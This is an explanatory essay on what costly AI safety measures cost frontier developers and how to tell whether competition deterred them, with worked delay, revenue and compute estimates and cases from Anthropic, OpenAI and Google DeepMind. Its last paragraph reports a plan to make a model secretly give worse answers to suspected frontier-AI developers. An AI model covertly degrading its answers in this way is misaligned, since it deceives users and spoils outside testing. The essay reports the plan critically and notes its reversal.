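# Costly AI safety measures under competition: what they cost and which ones developers forgo

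## What costly safety measures are and why rivals matter

Costly AI safety measures make an AI system less dangerous but require its developer to spend time, money or computing power, or to accept lower performance. The developer usually has competitors that could skip the same measures. For example, a developer may have a finished model and a safety test that needs eight more weeks, while a rival is about to release a model of similar ability. If the developer waits, it pays its testers for two more months, earns nothing from the new model during that time and may lose customers to the rival, some of them permanently. If it releases immediately, it keeps those customers but does not know what the test would have found. Eight weeks is a long time in this industry. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the median model to lead the capability index of Epoch AI, a research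 organisation, has stayed on top for about seven weeks.

The cost of a delay, and who bears it, depends partly on the stage of the work it interrupts.

### How a frontier developer builds and uses a model

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides a frontier developer's work into stages. The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of data, mostly text, images and audio. A pretraining run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a delay to it holds up every later stage.

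Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge, which developers then refine. One of their main methods is reinforcement learning (RL), in which they reward the model for the results of its actions or answers. The reward may come from people who compare answers or from an automatic check, such as whether code works. Much of the training to refuse dangerous requests happens at this stage. Developers also use RL to produce reasoning models, which write out intermediate text, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. Staff can read that text for signs of trouble.

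Training produces a set of model weights, the numbers that encode the trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for the training. The developer also cannot monitor how a thief uses the model, so securing the weights matters for safety as well as for commercial reasons.

Developers deploy a model externally when they sell customers access to it, and internally when they use it within the company, including for research on its successors. Internal deployment can begin well before any customer sees the model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know little about it. Delaying internal deployment does not directly reduce sales, but it slows the company's own research, which may in turn delay its next model.

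Most frontier developers have a safety framework, a published policy stating which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes the usual procedure, which is to test a model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and to hold back a model that is too risky until the safeguards are adequate. These policies remain largely voluntary, and some take account of what rivals do. Developers can also rewrite their own policies. In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promised to define its fourth level of safeguards before it reached the third. Obsolete reported in May 2025 that the company had released a third-level model without fully meeting that promise. Anthropic answered that the 2023 policy was outdated and that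 it had since defined the capability thresholds for the fourth level.

### The alignment tax

Researchers use "alignment tax" or "safety tax" to mean whatever extra a developer must spend or give up to make an AI system safe, compared with building it without that effort. Besides money, markovial and Dakara include developer time, computing power ("compute") and lost performance in their entry for the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. They describe two extremes. With no tax, a developer loses nothing by making the system safe and has no reason not to. At the maximum, making the system safe would leave it useless, so the developer must choose between an unsafe system and none. Real methods fall in between, though some proposals are close to the maximum. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of a rule that nobody build anything beyond the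 AI of 2010. The rule would be safe, but too many actors would gain too much by ignoring it.

Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, sorted these costs into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post published in or before January 2023.

A performance tax is a loss of ability relative to the same model without the safety work. When OpenAI trained the first version of InstructGPT, a variant of its GPT-3 model that follows instructions, the new model scored worse than its predecessor on some standard tests of question answering and translation. Mixing pretraining data back into the later training removed most of the loss, though not all. Leike proposed stating such losses as the extra compute a developer must spend, each time the model runs, to win back the old performance. If the safer model has to attempt every task twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100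 per cent. (His second example needs a correction. He put four attempts on a tenth of all tasks at 40 per cent, but those tasks needed one attempt anyway, so the extra compute is 30 per cent.)

A development tax is the effort and expense of the safety work itself. For InstructGPT this included software, researchers' time, compute and pay for the people who rated answers. Leike put the total at 5 to 20 per cent of GPT-3's development cost, which he called a pretty rough guess. Most of this expense does not grow with model size, so the same work would take up a smaller share of a larger model's budget.

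A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to make a pretrained model safe enough to release. Collecting examples, training, gathering ratings and evaluating took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3. By the time Leike wrote, the company could produce a fairly good model in three months by reusing code and data.

These figures are old and describe the work of making a chatbot helpful and inoffensive, so they are a poor guide to the time and money needed to check whether a model could help build a weapon or escape its operators' control. Leike warned that the reduction from nine months to three might not last, since more capable models would eventually need different methods. The three kinds of tax are still useful for analyzing a safety measure. The eight-week test mainly imposes a time-to-deployment tax, with a smaller development tax for staff and compute. If the test leads the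 developer to add a filter that also blocks harmless requests, customers will notice a performance tax too.

Some safety work has no net cost to the developer. Human raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter base GPT-3, because a base model is hard to steer towards what the user wants. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) uses the term "alignment subsidy" for cases where safety work raises a system's value, for instance by lowering the risk of lawsuits. Competition does not discourage such measures, because a profit-seeking company would want them anyway.

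In an April 2020 talk, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano drew a distinction that the field still uses, between getting developers to accept the cost of a safety measure, known as the alignment tax, and reducing that cost. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax* lists two ways to get the tax accepted, which are persuading individual developers and helping groups of them coordinate so that all accept it together. The tax can be reduced by advancing kinds of AI that are easier to make safe or by making existing kinds easier to make safe. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tries to reduce it by adding artificial text about AI behaviour to the data that developers already use in pretraining. This requires no new algorithm and had only a marginal effect on general capability in the paper's experiments. Reduction suits measures whose cost lies in engineering. It helps less with the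 eight-week test, unless a shorter test can provide the same information.

### Absolute and positional cost

Leike's three kinds describe the form a cost takes, but not how much of it comes from rivals. For that question, it is more useful to divide the cost of a measure into an absolute part and a positional part. The absolute cost is what would remain if there were no rival, such as compute spent or benefits delayed. The positional cost arises only because rivals gain ground while a developer is careful.

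In the eight-week example, the absolute costs are the testers' pay, the compute, the income from customers who would have bought the model in those weeks had it been the only one on the market, and the benefit those customers go without. The positional cost is the loss of customers who sign with the rival and stay there, plus the effects of whatever the rival does with its head start. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists the usual advantages of being first: making it expensive for users to switch, and securing data, hardware and skilled staff before they become scarce.

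Even a monopolist would have some reason to avoid expensive safety methods. Leike gave a reason for each of his three taxes: customers pay less for a weaker model, high development costs discourage the investment, and each day of delay loses income from people who would have paid for the model as it was. A company certain of being first would still do some safety work, and Askell and colleagues expected it to invest as far as customers, courts and regulators gave it reason to. That may not be very far, because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, and much of the harm from an accident would fall on people who never bought anything.

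Rivalry adds to these reasons by making speed more valuable. In Askell and colleagues' account, a company that cuts its safety work to move faster improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's. The others then have a reason to cut as well. If they all do, they end up in roughly the places they would have held anyway, each with a riskier system. Economists call this a collective action problem because every company would prefer that all were careful, but none gains by being careful alone.

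Leike thought that even a 10 per cent performance tax might be prohibitive in a market where customers can easily switch suppliers. He pointed to OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter limits than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted. He added that the products also differed in other ways, so the case illustrates his concern but does not prove it.

This division matters because coordination acts on only one of the two parts. If every developer waits eight weeks, none loses ground to rivals, but each must still pay its testers, and customers still go without the model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, relied on this when he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers slow down together, which he wrote would give them time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic has also warned investors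 about losing ground to rivals. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of the company, quotes its share prospectus as warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". A prospectus lists what might go wrong, so the passage shows that the company takes this risk seriously but not how large the risk is.

Positional cost may not always be large. Askell and colleagues conceded that being first may give only a weak advantage in AI, as it does in many industries, because later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Developers have little reason to race without that advantage.

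Competition can favour safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a market in which one company supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice, cost those firms money. A firm that prevents them has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, so competition generally leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. The supplier may spend too little because it does not receive the full benefit of preventing accidents. Frontier developers are mostly in the supplier's position. Tsoy also excluded catastrophic risks, the race to release first and the performance tax, since the analysis assumes that safety spending never makes the language model less useful. The result is a good reason not to assume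 that competition always harms safety, but it has little bearing on an eight-week delay.

Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which recruits choose a company for its responsible practices and other companies then copy those practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that the commercial race to the bottom is also "very real", and writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. This is the company's account of its own conduct, but if it is accurate, the risk of losing ground to rivals does not always determine what a company does.

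### Seven measures and two questions

Developers have adopted, promised or received proposals for many costly measures. Seven of them cover most of the stages described above:

- A developer can test a finished model for longer before releasing it.
- It can keep a model's chain of thought readable and so preserve monitorability, which is how far a reader of that text can predict or detect the model's behaviour.
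- It can adopt a scaling gate, a rule that forbids a larger training run until the company has reached a stated safety result, for instance in understanding how its models work inside.
- It can pause training or delay internal deployment, as Anthropic did when it moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, and when it held back the full internal use of an advanced model for further tests, according to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*.
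- It can withhold a finished model from the market or offer it only to selected users.
- It can protect its model weights against well-resourced thieves, for example by training its most sensitive models on computers to which very few people have access.
- It can reserve compute and staff for safety work, a cost that Mathur illustrates with Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

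Each of these measures raises two questions: how much it costs, and whether competition deters developers from taking it. Competitive deterrence means that a developer forgoes or weakens a measure because a rival would gain if the developer took it. A high cost is not enough to show this. A developer may skip the eight-week test because it expects to learn nothing, thinks the risk is small, or finds the test too costly in itself. Competition did not deter the developer if it would have released the model on the same day without any rivals.

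## How to estimate the cost of a safety measure

The cost of a safety measure is the difference between what happens to a developer that adopts it and what would have happened to the same developer without it. To estimate this, the analyst first describes what would have happened without the measure, then works out how much the measure delays the release, subtracting any time the developer recovers. Finally, the analyst prices lost revenue and extra compute separately, so that no loss is counted twice. The worked examples below use round numbers for illustration and are not estimates for any company.

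### From the length of a measure to the delay it causes

In the eight-week example, the company probably would not have released its model on the day training ended even without the long test, because even a careless company has work to do before a launch. Suppose it would have run a one-week test and then spent two weeks preparing servers and briefing large customers. The model would have gone on sale three weeks after training ended. With the long test, staff can do half of the preparation during the test and half afterwards, so the model goes on sale nine weeks after training ended. The eight-week test therefore delays the release by six weeks.

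In general:

d = M − s − r

The net delay is d = M − s − r, where M is the length of the measure, s is the part of it that replaces work the developer would have done anyway, and r is the time the developer recovers by doing other necessary work meanwhile. In the example, d = 8 − 1 − 1 = 6 weeks.

Recovered time offsets a delay only if it shortens the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines the finishing date. If engineers spend the wait improving the model's writing style, their work is useful but doesn't bring the release forward. Likewise, a measure causes no delay if it doesn't affect the critical path. For example, a safety team that studies last year's model while colleagues train the next one adds to the company's spending on salaries and compute but doesn't delay the next model's release.

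The effect of a delay on the release date is harder to estimate when the delay comes at an early stage. A developer that starts pretraining six weeks late still has months of work ahead and may catch up, for instance by giving later stages more chips. It may also fall further behind if another project needs those chips. An estimate made on the day of the announcement should therefore treat six weeks as a starting value for the release delay.

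The analyst must also decide what rivals do in the counterfactual. Holding their behaviour fixed gives the full cost to the developer. Repeating the calculation with no rivals gives the absolute cost. The positional cost is the full cost minus the absolute cost.

### Six weeks as a share of a lead

If a safety measure delays a developer that is ahead, it is useful to compare the delay with the developer's lead. Amodei did this when he announced Anthropic's six-week delay. According to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, he called the delay substantial because American developers seldom lead one another by more than a few months, and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is about 46 per cent of the lead over an American rival. It is about 23 per cent of a six-month lead over a Chinese developer and 12 per cent of a 12-month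 lead. These percentages assume that the rival keeps its pace and that the delayed developer never makes up the time.

A delay can also be expressed in capability, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many standard tests into a single scale. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI calculated from data of 1 September 2026 that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. At that rate, a six-week delay corresponds to 14 × 42/365, or about 1.6 points.

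According to Epoch AI, when it launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. If that relation still holds, a difference of 1.6 points corresponds to a time horizon about a quarter longer.

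This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.7, with a 90 per cent interval from 159.0 to 164.9, so an outsider could not tell from the index whether a developer had waited six weeks.

A six-week wait is 86 per cent of the median time a model spends in first place, which is seven weeks. This does not necessarily mean that a developer that waits gives up nearly a whole turn in first place, because the median is for models, not companies. The Decoder counts 17 changes of lead since February 2024, and in many of them a company overtook its own model. Four successive OpenAI models held first place from 11 December 2025 to 9 June 2026, although none led for more than eight weeks.

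The count can be redone by company using Epoch AI's September table. After Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took first place in February 2024, sixteen more models did so, but the lead passed to a different company only eight times. The median turn in the lead lasted about 11 weeks, so a six-week delay is a little over half of a typical turn. Eight turns are a small sample, and they ranged from 16 days to seven months.

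### Measured gaps between developers

The same data show how far apart developers are. The table lists each company's highest-scoring model as of 1 September 2026. The last column shows how long after the first model from any company with at least that score each model was released.

| Developer | Best model | Release (2026) | Score | Points behind the leader | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
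| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 0 | led on release |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 0.8 | led on release |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August | 157.1 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 2 August | 156.4 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 12 August | 156.2 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 13 August | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.2 |
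| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August | 155.2 | 7.3 | 5.9 |

Anthropic and OpenAI were 0.8 points apart, which is about three weeks of progress at the average rate and well within the margin of error. A six-week delay at either company could easily decide which is ahead. The same delay would have used up roughly a quarter of the lead over Google, xAI or Meta. "A few months" is a fair summary of the American field, but it leaves out how much closer Anthropic and OpenAI were to each other than to the rest.

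The lags in months are less precise than they look. If Meta's model had scored a tenth of a point lower, an older OpenAI model would have been the first to match it, and Meta's lag would have risen from about six months to nearly eight. The ranking has also changed since September, though the same two companies still lead. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a new statistical method for the index, dated 4 November 2026, so it would be unwise to subtract September scores from newer ones. It also lists a report from later that month in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra appear as the top two models.

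Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. In the September data, Moonshot's lag was near the short end of that range and below Amodei's figure of six to 12 months. Both the September figure and Amodei's could be right, because the index covers only models that people outside the company can test, and American developers sometimes hold back a strong model, as Anthropic did with Mythos for four months. The gap between released models may therefore be smaller than the gap between the companies' in-house models.

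A similar caution applies to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and eight index points. It also notes some evidence that their developers tune them more heavily to standard tests, which would make the true gap larger. It is safer to report both averages than to derive one from the other, because eight points would take about seven months at the usual rate of progress. The two may differ because the lag in months counts only the time until an open model matches an older closed one, while the gap in points keeps growing until the next open release.

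### Revenue

The revenue a developer loses through a delay has a temporary part and a lasting part:

lost revenue = ΔR × d + q × R × L

ΔR is the yearly revenue the new model adds beyond what the company's existing models would earn, and d is the net delay in years. In the lasting part, R is the yearly revenue from customers who might switch, q is the share of that revenue that moves to a rival, and L is the number of years the customers who left stay away after the model's release.

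If a release adds $20 billion a year in revenue and comes six weeks late, the temporary loss is $20 billion × 42/365, or about $2.3 billion. For scale, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, up 45 per cent in three months. That is an increase of about $5.2 billion a quarter, or $21 billion a year. The $20 billion assumed here for one release is therefore about as much as Anthropic gained from all sources in that quarter, which is large but not absurd.

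Sales usually build up over time. If the successor still arrives on its original date, the delayed model therefore loses six weeks of sales at the end of its life, when they are highest, and ΔR should be the level that sales would have reached by the time the successor replaced it. If the successor is late as well, the company also loses six weeks of whatever the successor would have added, and the same applies to each later generation until the company is back on schedule.

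To get from lost revenue to lost profit, an analyst should also subtract what the developer would have spent on serving the missing customers. Mowshowitz reports an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent for the same quarter, but applying that margin to the $2.3 billion would understate the loss, because an operating margin is calculated after also deducting costs, such as salaries, that a company pays whether or not its model is late.

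The lasting part of the loss is entirely positional. The temporary part is mostly an absolute cost, except where ΔR includes customers the new model would have won from rivals.

### Compute

Analysts most easily count a loss twice when they include compute spending. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That is about $770 million a week, or $4.6 billion over six weeks. Adding this sum to the $2.3 billion of lost revenue would count the same loss twice.

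Much of the compute bill is for inference, or running finished models. Epoch AI estimates, from reporting by The Information, that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. If the split is still the same, training accounts for about 60 per cent of the spending, and the delayed run accounts for only part of the training share.

The developer also owes most of the money whether or not it delays. Windows Report's *Anthropic Reportedly Paying SpaceX $15 Billion Per Year* describes a contract under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through 2029 to use its data centres. A company with such a contract pays the same rent whether it starts a training run in November or in January, so the rent isn't part of the cost of the delay. The delay costs the developer the difference between what the chips would have produced and what they produce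 instead. If that difference consists of lost sales, it is already in the revenue estimate.

Suppose half of the training chips sit idle for all six weeks. At Anthropic's rate of spending, their rent is about $1.4 billion (half of 60 per cent of $4.6 billion). That is a reasonable estimate of the value of the research the company could have done with them, but it belongs in the total only if the revenue estimate leaves that research out. If the company moves the chips to other training it needed anyway, the cost is close to zero.

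Compute is a separate cost when a measure, such as testing, uses chips that the developer would not otherwise have needed, or when a safeguard makes every answer more expensive. In the second case, the yearly cost is the inference bill multiplied by the share of answers affected and by the percentage of extra compute each one needs. Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year in total, 40 per cent of it on inference, so a safeguard that adds 5 per cent to the compute for every answer would cost about $0.8 billion a year. Because this cost recurs, after three years it would exceed the temporary loss from a one-time release delay.

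A percentage cost is hard to interpret without its base, because a large percentage of a small amount can still be small. Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* gives the example of using AI systems to do alignment research. If that research would otherwise cost 1 per cent of a new model's development budget, even a 1,000 per cent tax would raise its cost to only 11 per cent of the budget.

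The same rule against double counting applies to the lead. The share of a lead, the index points and the weeks at the top all measure the same delay in different units, so an analyst should not price each one and add up the results. An analyst should count a lost lead separately only for effects that the revenue estimate omits, such as difficulty in hiring or slower research on the next model.

### Which assumption matters most

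The following table varies the inputs to the revenue formula one or two at a time.

| Case | Delay | Revenue added per year | Customers who stay away | Lost revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 6 weeks | $20 billion | none | $2.3 billion |
| Half the delay | 3 weeks | $20 billion | none | $1.2 billion |
| Smaller release | 6 weeks | $5 billion | none | $0.6 billion |
| Some switching | 6 weeks | $20 billion | 5% of the added revenue, for 1 year | $3.3 billion |
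| Heavy switching | 6 weeks | $20 billion | 20% of the added revenue, for 2 years | $10.3 billion |
| Older customers leave too | 6 weeks | $20 billion | 5% of $67 billion in existing revenue, for 1 year | $5.7 billion |

The revenue lost during a delay is proportional to the length of the delay and the size of the release, and a company can estimate both from its own plans and past launches. The loss from customers switching to competitors is much harder to predict and can outweigh all the other costs. When only the new model's revenue is at risk, this lasting loss exceeds the temporary one if the share of customers who switch, multiplied by how long they stay away, is greater than the length of the delay (q × L > d). For a six-week delay, the threshold is about one customer in nine staying away for a year.

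There is little evidence on how readily customers switch models. Leike feared even small losses in performance from safety measures because API customers can switch so easily, but they can also easily switch back. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to a period when its models compared poorly with those of OpenAI and others, and he thinks growth was probably recovering in the fourth. If he is right, customers respond quickly when a competitor has a better model, but the developer's loss can be temporary. However, this is only one quarter at one company, and he notes that seasonal effects may also have contributed.

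The main uncertainty in the capability estimate is the rate of progress. Epoch AI's rate for non-reasoning models was only 6 points a year, at which six weeks of progress would add 0.7 points. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that progress had sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024, so the rate can change within a couple of years. It may be changing again, as WPXI cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the index rate doubled too, six weeks would add 3.2 points. The best scores of released models stayed close to a straight line up to June 2026, so they showed no sign of such a doubling.

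The choice of rival affects the estimate more than the rate of progress does. A six-week delay is twice as long as the September gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, but only 12 per cent of a 12-month lead over China. An estimate that expresses a delay as a share of a lead should therefore name the rival.

### Common errors

An outsider can easily mistake redeployed compute for idle compute. StanislavKrym (2026) posted Amodei's announcement on the forum LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. A reader called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would now spend the time and compute on their later training, "as part of a natural cycle". If so, the measure cost the company very little. Another reader replied that using the announcement as cover for racing ahead would be so egregious that somebody inside would report it.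 That is a reason to doubt that Anthropic was deceiving people, but its chips could be busy without any deception, because Amodei announced only that one training run would start late.

An estimate should also count only the part of a delay that safety work caused. Large projects run late for ordinary reasons, such as late chips or software faults. Suppose that safety work holds up a training run for six weeks, but the data centre would not have been ready for the first four of them anyway. The safety work then delayed the run by only two weeks. If the data centre had been six weeks late, the safety work would have caused no delay, even though the company could truthfully say that it had spent six weeks on safety. Some of the work, such as securing model weights, may also serve business purposes, and the company might eventually have done part of it even without any concern for safety.

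Finally, a company's own figure is unaudited. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's documents are the only source for the original and new dates of its training run. Its author still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus that it had delayed a run "for more than a month", and a false statement there carries legal risk. This is better evidence that a delay happened than of exactly how long it lasted, so a careful estimate would use a range. If the net delay were 30 days instead of 42, the temporary loss in the $20 billion example would fall from $2.3 billion to $1.6 billion.

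## How to tell whether competition deterred a measure

Developers seldom publish a full account of why they dropped a safety measure, so outsiders usually have to infer the reason. Competition deterred a developer from taking a measure if four conditions hold:

1. The measure was available. Someone knew how to carry it out, and the developer had the staff, compute and time to do it.
2. The developer had practised the measure, promised it or endorsed it.
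3. The developer then dropped the measure or weakened it.
4. Rivals were the reason. Without them, the developer would have kept the measure as it was.

Suppose a company tested each of its last two models for eight weeks but tests the next one for only three. This meets the first three conditions, but it doesn't show whether the fourth is met. The company may have automated the work, learned that the last five weeks of testing never revealed anything new, or hurried because a rival was about to launch.

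The second condition excludes measures that nobody at the company ever wanted, but it also means the test can undercount deterrence. If competition is so fierce that staff never propose a measure, the company has no practice or promise to abandon, so the test misses that case.

Anthropic's 2023 promise to define its fourth level of safeguards before reaching the third is a case that clearly meets only some of the conditions. According to Obsolete, the promise covered both capability thresholds and "warning sign evaluations", which are tests meant to show when a model is getting close to a threshold. By May 2025 the company had published thresholds but not the detailed evaluations, so the second and third conditions hold. The first is doubtful, because designing tests for abilities that no model yet had may have been harder than Anthropic expected. There is no evidence for the fourth, since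 Anthropic did not mention rivals in its explanation.

### Ranking the evidence about motive

The best evidence for the fourth condition is a clause in a developer's safety framework that loosens a requirement when rivals do not match it. The company wrote the clause before the decision in question, itself named competition as the cause, and has to defend the clause in public. Statements that carry legal liability, such as those in a share prospectus, are the next best evidence, because investors can sue over false ones. A named executive's explanation is weaker, because the executive risks only embarrassment if it is wrong, and blaming rivals is more flattering than admitting that a measure was too expensive. Anonymous staff may know things that executives will not admit, but readers can't check what they saw or whether they have a grievance.

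Timing alone is the weakest evidence. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safety fell behind. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that the company had closed a $30 billion funding round twelve days earlier. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that on the day the new policy came out, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use of its models. OpenAI, Google and xAI were also regularly releasing strong models during this period. Going by the dates alone, one could therefore attribute the change to investors, the Pentagon or rivals. Even Tech Trenches, which is hostile to Anthropic, does not claim that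 the rise in the company's valuation caused the change. The Pentagon's deadline may have been a coincidence, since it concerned a different set of rules.

### Framework clauses about rivals

Anthropic's current policy contains the strongest kind of evidence that competition deterred a measure. The Indian Express reports that, under version 3.0, the company will not stop developing a model it classifies as dangerous if a competitor has already released a comparable or better one. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the previous policy was that Anthropic would stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the model would be safe.

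Other developers have reserved similar freedom. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to announce the adjustment. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said that whether it adopted the measures would depend partly on whether other developers adopted similar ones. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023. The changes it described at the time, such as closer monitoring and stronger safeguards in later training, made its practice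 stricter, so they do not meet the third condition.

A clause that permits a company to do less is evidence about a particular decision only when the company uses it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reads the new RSP as a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. If he is right, the text is a guide to how the company's leaders think but does little to bind them.

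Two arguments can support a clause about rivals. The first is that a careful company would lose ground to them. The second is that holding back a dangerous model protects hardly anyone once a rival is selling an equally dangerous one. Only the first is competitive deterrence, because a company persuaded by the second would drop the measure even if its rivals gained nothing from its restraint.

Anthropic's exception refers to a model that a competitor has already released, which fits the argument about reduced benefit. The company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, came closer to the argument about lost ground when he told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But according to Tech Trenches, he also made the reduced-benefit argument, saying that the world is no safer if one company pauses while the rest race ahead. He may have believed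 both, as many people at these companies probably do. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested, similarly, that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

### Anthropic's share prospectus

Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus a company must file before it first sells shares to the American public, became public on 26 October 2026. It contains about 94 pages of risks, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic warned in it that safety measures could slow its gains relative to competitors. The fuller wording in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* specifies competitors "that do not adopt similar constraints", which makes this a positional cost. Anthropic also warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it trailing competitors, according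 to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. It has reason to worry, because models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of its revenue in the latest quarter.

Legal liability discourages companies from inventing risks, but it also encourages them to list every risk they can think of, in case investors later complain that they hid one. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a long list of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The warning about competitors is therefore better evidence that Anthropic fears losing ground than that it gave up any measure to keep up. The same filing also disclosed a measure that Anthropic took anyway, delaying its next pretraining run.

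The prospectus also contains stronger hints that competition deters some measures. Mowshowitz, who read the full text, concludes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He adds that the company's core plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. A company that believes this has a strong competitive reason to avoid any measure that slows its internal research. The disclosed delay may be consistent with that belief, since a company may accept losing a few weeks on its own and still refuse a lasting slowdown.

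What developers say about safety also depends on their audience. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was playing down its willingness to pay for safety to look like a normal company. If so, an analyst who relied on the prospectus would overestimate how much competition deterred safety measures, while one who relied on Amodei's essays, written partly for people who want more caution, might underestimate it.

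A change in share price can be poor independent evidence of how costly a delay is, because investors may be trading for other reasons. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when its six-week delay made headlines, Tech Trenches reports. But index funds had to buy the stock at the close that day, so the rise is very little evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

### Explanations that do not involve rivals

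Before concluding that competition deterred a measure, an analyst should consider at least four other explanations.

The developer may doubt that the measure works. If so, it should be willing to drop the measure even with a comfortable lead, and it has no reason to recommend the measure to others.

A developer may forgo a measure because it doesn't know how to carry it out. In his review of Anthropic's new RSP, Mowshowitz cites a suggestion by the commentator aysja that Anthropic may not trust itself to measure the capabilities that would trigger a pause. A company can't reliably follow a rule if it can't tell when the rule applies, and that alone could explain a looser policy, whatever rivals were doing.

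A company may drop a safeguard to save money rather than to keep up with rivals. Separating absolute cost from positional cost helps to tell which. If a safeguard adds $0.8 billion a year to the inference bill and drives almost no customers to rivals, nearly all of its cost is absolute, meaning the company would bear it even without competition. A company that drops such a safeguard is probably cutting expenses.

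Politics can also push a company away from a safety measure, or make it cautious about defending one. In February 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic later warned investors that its positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "political backlash", according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. The Indian Express presents the February revision of the RSP as an adjustment to a regulatory climate that favours growth. Anthropic cited the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal regulation as reasons for the change.

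Protest from users and researchers can also lead a developer to drop or change a safety measure. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to secretly give worse answers to people who seemed to be using the model to develop frontier AI. Researchers objected that this would spoil academic testing and make the model untrustworthy. By the evening of the next day, the company had switched to openly passing such requests to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. The objections are enough to explain the reversal without pointing to a rival's gains.

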